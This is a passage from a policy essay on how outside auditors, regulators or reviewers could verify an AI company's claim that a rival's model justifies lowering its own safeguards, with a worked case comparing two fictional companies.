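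Surveys can fill some gaps. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped it test for key risks, and that assessors had received early and near-final versions of its o3 model. But this information comes from OpenAI, which decides how much to reveal, and a careless rival could decline to answer.

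Journalists can press for explanations, and have already drawn attention to the terms of OpenAI's assessments. They may also obtain leaked documents that no official checker has asked for. Their work is harder when a company has published nothing. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the documentation for DeepSeek's open-weight model v3.2 mentioned no safety tests before release. Hashim acknowledged that the company might have run tests and not published the results, and that outsiders couldn't know. He also thought v3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous.

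DeepSeek's silence was a reason to worry about its practices, but it did not show that v3.2 had crossed a threshold. A company could be tempted to treat it as proof, which Hashim did not do. Hashim warned that conduct like DeepSeek's strengthens the argument for American companies to cut corners, because one more dangerous model may seem harmless if others will exist anyway. Good reporting on a careless rival could therefore be used to argue for lower safeguards elsewhere, even when the reporter meant the opposite.

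### The checkers compared

The table lists only those who could act in November 2026, so it leaves out New York's new office and the Illinois audits. Its entries are for a case in which OpenAI had made an adjustment under section 4.3.

| Checker | What it may see | Can it examine both companies? | Who pays it | Can it publish? | Can it block the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Model reports, requested information and the models themselves | Yes, if both offer their models in the EU | EU public funds | Partly, within confidentiality rules | Yes, through restrictions or a recall, if the risk or a breach justifies them |
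| California's attorney general | Published frameworks and whatever a subpoena yields | Yes in principle, if both fall under California law | The state | Yes, for example in a complaint | Only through a court |
| UK AISI | Models that developers agree to share | Yes, if both agree | The British government | Selected results | No |
| US CAISI | Models that developers agree to share, and open-weight models | Yes, if both agree or the weights are public | The US government | Selected results | No |
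| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Selected models, records and staff at OpenAI | No, under these agreements | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its costs | Yes, after redactions; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models | No, though Transluce can go to the board's committee |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | No, under this agreement | METR relies mainly on donors | Yes, without approval and with limited redactions | No |
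| Frontier Model Forum | What members choose to share | Only if both are members and cooperate | Its members | Yes, but on their behalf | No |
| Researchers and journalists | Public products, documents and leaks | Yes, from the outside | Donors, universities, readers and others | Yes | No |

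## How an independent determination could work

To settle OpenAI's claim about a rival, an outsider would need access to information inside both companies and the power to keep OpenAI's safeguards in place until the answer was known. In 2026 researchers, AI companies and politicians published several proposals that would provide part of that access and power. Most of them address larger problems than competitor clauses, so working out what each would change here takes some inference.

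### Auditors who check what companies claim

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to verify developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to unpublished company information. Several of the authors work at GovAI, and one, Noemi Dreksler, also co-wrote its October 2025 brief on competitor clauses. Auditors would also compare a company's practices with its own published policy. That would include section 4.3 of OpenAI's policy, so an auditor could ask what the company had done to "rigorously confirm" that a rival met the conditions.

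Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. At AAL-1, which matches the best of current practice, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but auditors at AAL-3 would take still less on trust, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

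A competitor clause may not require the highest level of audit at both companies. A rival that deceives its auditor will probably exaggerate its own safeguards, in which case OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place. If OpenAI deceives the auditor, for example by leaving out tests in which the rival's safeguards held, it may weaken its own safeguards on false grounds. The auditor therefore has more reason to be suspicious of OpenAI. An AAL-2 audit of each company might be enough, but an audit of OpenAI alone would not be enough at any level, because most of the missing facts are at the rival.

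The auditor would also need a scale for comparing two companies' safeguards. GovAI's proposed "safeguard levels" for biological misuse could become one if someone developed them.

### Letting the government block a model

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators employee-like access so that they can "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". A competitor clause is one of those commitments. The evaluators would report what they found but could not stop anything.

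His second essay, published on 30 November, goes further. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants state agencies or licensed third parties to carry out mandatory tests. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, they could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Regulators could also stop the training or deployment of a model that had passed certain capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. (Amodei had already made the general case in June, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.)

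A law like this would greatly limit the use of competitor clauses. OpenAI could not lower its safeguards below the legal minimum, whatever a rival had done, unless Congress wrote an exception. OpenAI could still use section 4.3 to lower safeguards that exceed the minimum.

Amodei argues that the public is in danger if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments, and wants the law to make careless companies take more precautions. Defenders of competitor clauses similarly say that one careless company makes everyone else's caution less useful, but they conclude that the other companies can then take fewer precautions.

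Much would depend on the details of the law. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill by Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This threshold is far lower than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which begins at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also appears to be absolute, so a model that threatened 100 deaths would exceed it even if a rival's model threatened 100 as well.

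In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note that California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define some of its critical safety incidents. Such numbers make a clear trigger but miss real, more moderate harm. They are also harder to use for blocking a model, because someone has to forecast the deaths instead of counting them.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* says the draft would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Having a single agency would avoid conflicting determinations, and the department already houses CAISI, but nobody else could correct it if it made a mistake or gave in to political pressure. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, which might allow a second opinion.

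Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but doubts that tests and audits would have "teeth". He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company like xAI or Meta would find hard to game. The same doubt would apply to a company's report on a rival if the company only had to file it and nobody could reject it.

### Shared thresholds, or no clause at all

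On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Under the proposal, Anews reports, developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

If every developer accepted such thresholds, OpenAI would have less need to compare itself with the least careful developer. It would ask whether each company had met the common standard, and a breach would be a reason to act against the company responsible. But the proposed first threshold would not settle a dispute about biology safeguards, because a developer might monitor its model very well and still have weak protection against a patient novice with several accounts.

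Companies could also delete their competitor clauses. OpenAI would then have to justify its safeguards without pointing to a rival, and nobody would have to find out how many accounts the rival bans. But OpenAI might maintain expensive safeguards that achieve little because attackers can use an unprotected model elsewhere. Deleting the clause would also accomplish less than it seems to, because OpenAI could still consider rivals in its ordinary safeguard review or restore the clause later.

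Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Under such a law, a company could not defend building a superintelligent system by pointing to a competitor. But models that only help novices with known weapons would presumably remain legal, and companies are most likely to invoke a competitor clause for those models.

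### Who may open a case, and with what evidence

Lawmakers, or the companies themselves, could agree on a narrower rule that no company may lower a safeguard because of a rival until an outside reviewer has confirmed that the rival released a comparably dangerous model. They would first have to decide who can open a case.

The simplest choice for who opens a case is the company that wants to lower its safeguards. It has the motive and much of the evidence, and it should have to persuade someone. But if only that company can file, the reviewer will never see a case in which the company reached the same result under section 4.2 and told no one. An auditor or regulator who finds that a rival's model was among the reasons for a release should therefore also be able to open a case. There is an argument for including the rival too, because it knows when its own safeguards have improved. But it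 could easily use an unlimited right to open cases to harass a competitor, so it may be better to let it ask only that an existing finding be reopened.

A short file would be quicker to prepare and would suit an obvious case, such as an unprotected open-weight model. For a closed model, the reviewer would need considerably more:

- the exact version of the rival's model, and the dates of the tests
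- results for both companies' models after equally thorough elicitation
- the effort it takes to get past each company's safeguards, measured in the same way
- the particular safeguards the company wants to lower, and by how much
- an estimate of how many misusers would use the rival's model anyway
- every relevant test the company ran, including those that went against it

The last item matters because a company that runs ten tests could otherwise submit only the two that support its claim. In a post on trustworthy third-party evaluations, OpenAI recommends that a report state which claim its test setup was meant to support. It explains that the "harness", the tools and software around a model, can change the result. A test showing that the rival's model can write working exploits with a good harness may therefore be weak evidence of what a novice could do with the ordinary product.

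Even a complete form can require facts that nobody has. Gomez and colleagues tested criteria for escalating AI incidents on ten documented cases. They found that a trigger depends on definitions, and the definitions depend on data that someone can observe, so a gap in either makes the trigger unreliable. They were studying incident reports, but section 4.3 has both gaps, because it doesn't define "comparable" and OpenAI can't see where the people it refuses go next. A reviewer would have to define the terms before the first case and say what happens when a company can't supply the data.

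### How the rival is heard and what counts as proof

Brundage and colleagues would give an audited company structured opportunities to correct factual errors. When a company claims that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model, the rival has the most to correct but may not be the company under audit.

The reviewer could decide without hearing from the rival, which is fastest and probably acceptable for an open-weight model that anyone can test. A full hearing in which each company challenges the other's evidence would expose more errors, but it would also show competitors how to bypass each other's safeguards. For closed models, a confidential written reply from the rival seems a reasonable compromise. The reviewer would send the rival a summary of the claims, check the reply with its own tests, and tell the applicant only the conclusion.

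If a rival refuses to answer, it is safer for the reviewer to make no finding. Treating silence as proof of weak safeguards would give rivals a strong incentive to cooperate, but a company can be silent for other reasons, including distrust of the reviewer, and a wrong inference would lower protection. Making no finding lets an uncooperative rival stop the applicant from lowering its safeguards, which is frustrating for the applicant but leaves the public no worse protected than before.

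The reviewer also needs a standard of proof, which should apply to the determination as a whole. An ordinary standard, such as "more likely than not", could be dangerously weak if applied to each finding separately. If three independent findings each had a 51% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 13% (0.51³).

The probability required for approval depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the determination is right. If wrongly lowering safeguards does nine times as much harm as wrongly keeping them, approval does less expected harm than refusal only when 9(1 − *p*) is less than *p*, that is, when *p* is above 90%. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. Companies would surely disagree about the ratio of harms, which is the right quantity to argue about. The threshold should be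 higher when the company can't reverse its decision, for example because it plans to release a model's weights.

### What happens while the reviewer decides

A company could lower its safeguards at once and restore them if the reviewer disagreed. This would be fast, and for some closed products the change would be easy to reverse. But the company cannot take back dangerous instructions its model has already given out. Keeping the safeguards until the reviewer decides avoids this problem, though it usually means some weeks of extra cost. An exception for the kind of emergency that Anthropic imagined in 2023 might be sensible if someone other than the company declares the emergency.

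The time limit has to be long enough for actual testing. Mother Jones reports that the three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach initially had only two days on site and eventually had six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. A reviewer comparing two companies might face a similar amount.

Amodei has proposed, for a different problem, that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors, which gives an idea of how long a delay the industry might tolerate. InfoCom reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait. Two weeks might be enough to check an open-weight model against a good file, but a closed model could easily need 60 days.

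If the deadline passes without a decision, the rule could count the application as either approved or refused. Automatic approval would put pressure on a slow reviewer, but it would also reward a company for filing thousands of pages in the final week. Automatic refusal would keep the safeguards in place, and the company could file again.

### What is published, and when the finding ends

The reviewer could publish only its result, which would protect secrets but tell outsiders little about how good the reviewer was. Brundage and colleagues suggest redacted reports for the public and full ones for boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. The reviewer should also be free to describe the limits of its work, such as an interview it requested but did not get. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and made it an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI.

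Reviewers need to publish their refusals as well as their approvals. Otherwise, a company could take a rejected claim to one reviewer after another until one agreed. A public register listing the date, capability area and outcome of each decision would reveal this without naming the rival.

An approval also has to expire. A fixed date is easy to enforce, but it may leave the applicant's safeguards low for weeks after the rival has fixed its own. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings include explicit assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A finding about a competitor could lapse when the rival withdraws the model or improves its protection, or when the applicant releases a more capable model. Such changes can be hard to notice, particularly if the company doesn't announce them. Adding a fixed date would limit how long an approval could last after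 an unnoticed change.

### A case from filing to expiry

Imagine two companies, Larch and Quill. The law requires the reviewer to be 90% sure and allows expected successful misuse to rise by at most 5%. Larch wants to lower the biology safeguards on its chatbot because Quill has released a closed model. According to Larch's file, the two models are about equally capable, but an attacker needs 100 hours to get past Larch's safeguards and 20 to get past Quill's. Larch estimates that 95% of misusers already use Quill's model.

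Larch's safeguards stay in place. The reviewer sends Quill a summary, and Quill replies in confidence that Larch's testers never encountered its account bans. The reviewer's team counts the time lost to bans, as in the earlier example, and gets a total of 100 hours, the same as Larch's. On day 30 the reviewer rejects the application and records the refusal in the register without naming Quill.

Four months later Quill publishes the model's weights, so a ban no longer stops anyone, and Larch files again. The reviewer removes the refusals from a downloaded copy, confirms that the model is as capable as Larch says, and accepts the first two findings. It does not accept the 95%, because running the model takes expensive hardware and few services host an unprotected copy. The evidence supports only about 70%.

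At the success rates in the earlier switching example, the reduction Larch wants would raise expected successes by 29%. A much smaller reduction would raise them by about 4%. The reviewer approves the smaller reduction for 90 days and starts a running total. If Larch applied for another 4% increase, the total would be about 8%, which is over the limit. Gomez and colleagues describe a similar rule in European financial regulation that requires firms to add up computer incidents that share a root cause.

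On day 60, Larch launches a more capable model. The approval named the old model, so the new one needs full safeguards until Larch files again. Larch has already spent much effort on a modest relaxation and might reasonably conclude that applying again is not worthwhile.

### How much a reviewer would help

A reviewer can improve decisions without being right every time. Suppose a company's determination is right only if three independent findings are all right, and each finding is right 80% of the time. About 51 of every 100 determinations the company files will then be right. If the reviewer rejects 70% of the 49 wrong ones and, by mistake, 10% of the 51 right ones, about 61 determinations will remain, and about 46 of those will be right.

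| Stage | Right | Wrong | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed by the company | 51 | 49 | 51% |
| Approved by one reviewer | 46 | 15 | 76% |
| Approved by a second, independent reviewer too | 41 | 4 | about 90% |

The first reviewer blocks about 34 wrong determinations and 5 right ones, but almost a quarter of the approvals are still mistaken, which would fall well short of a 90% standard. To meet that standard alone, the reviewer would have to reject about 90% of the wrong determinations instead of 70%.

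Better applications would help about as much as a second reviewer. If the company got each finding right 90% of the time, 73% of its determinations would be right before anyone reviewed them and 89% after one review. A company that expects a refusal might prepare its case more carefully or decide not to file a weak one.

These figures depend on the reviewer having its own evidence. A reviewer who only reread the company's file might catch 30% of the wrong determinations, and 57% of approvals would then be right, hardly better than without a review.

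### Objections to outside review

During the review, a company can keep selling its model with full safeguards and has to wait only for permission to weaken them. Companies will still complain that the delay lets rivals win customers, which would be a serious objection if the rule kept products off the market. A company may lose some business to a laxer competitor in those weeks, but the 34 wrong determinations blocked in every 100 seem worth that.

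Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Mowshowitz observes that even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to hide, which makes employee-like access expensive and annoying to provide. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see certain material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest AI-written summaries of material that is too sensitive to share, though these would need care. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often missing key details, wrong or overconfident. A competitor case should require disclosing fewer secrets than a full audit, since the reviewer has to know how well Quill's bans work but not how Quill trained its model.

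Competition law may also be an obstacle, because rivals that exchange product details or agree on how much protection to offer could appear to be colluding. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will need government support, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he suggests limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety. A reviewer who hears each company separately would reduce the problem, because Larch and Quill would never see each other's evidence. If the companies set up the scheme themselves, their agreement to use it might still need an exemption, but a law imposing the scheme would avoid that question.

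The industry might also capture the reviewer. A private auditor may depend on the companies for its income, and Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each of its assessors. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms, disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods and new ways of paying auditors. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, with standards that the government approves. It would be modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Several of the researchers work at organisations that evaluate AI companies and could gain from a larger market for audits, so it is to their credit that they want someone to police it. Companies could capture a public agency too, as Anthropic's work on its own draft bill suggests. Publishing refusals and reasons would at least let outsiders notice a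 reviewer who approves every claim.

A finding might also advertise a dangerous model to people who want to misuse it. The reviewer can warn the rival first, leave out the name and the method of attack, and wait for a fix if one is possible. These steps help little with an open-weight model, because its developer can't recall it. The risk exists even without a reviewer, since OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. A reviewer who refused more applications would probably reduce the risk, because there would be fewer adjustments to announce.

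The reviewer will have no access to some rivals, most obviously those in China. InfoCom reports that President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) reports that Amodei responds with a proposal to combine domestic regulation with export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres, and strong security for model weights. These measures could slow Chinese developers, but they wouldn't show a reviewer how a Chinese company protects its models. NDTV Profit adds that Amodei wants agreements with authoritarian governments to address the risk of secret non-compliance.

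The reviewer doesn't need jurisdiction over the developer of an open-weight model, because it can download a copy. If the model is closed and its developer won't cooperate, the reviewer would usually be unable to make a finding, and the American company would keep its safeguards even if the foreign one had none. A government might know more than a private auditor because it has intelligence services, so there is a case for leaving decisions about such models to a public body.
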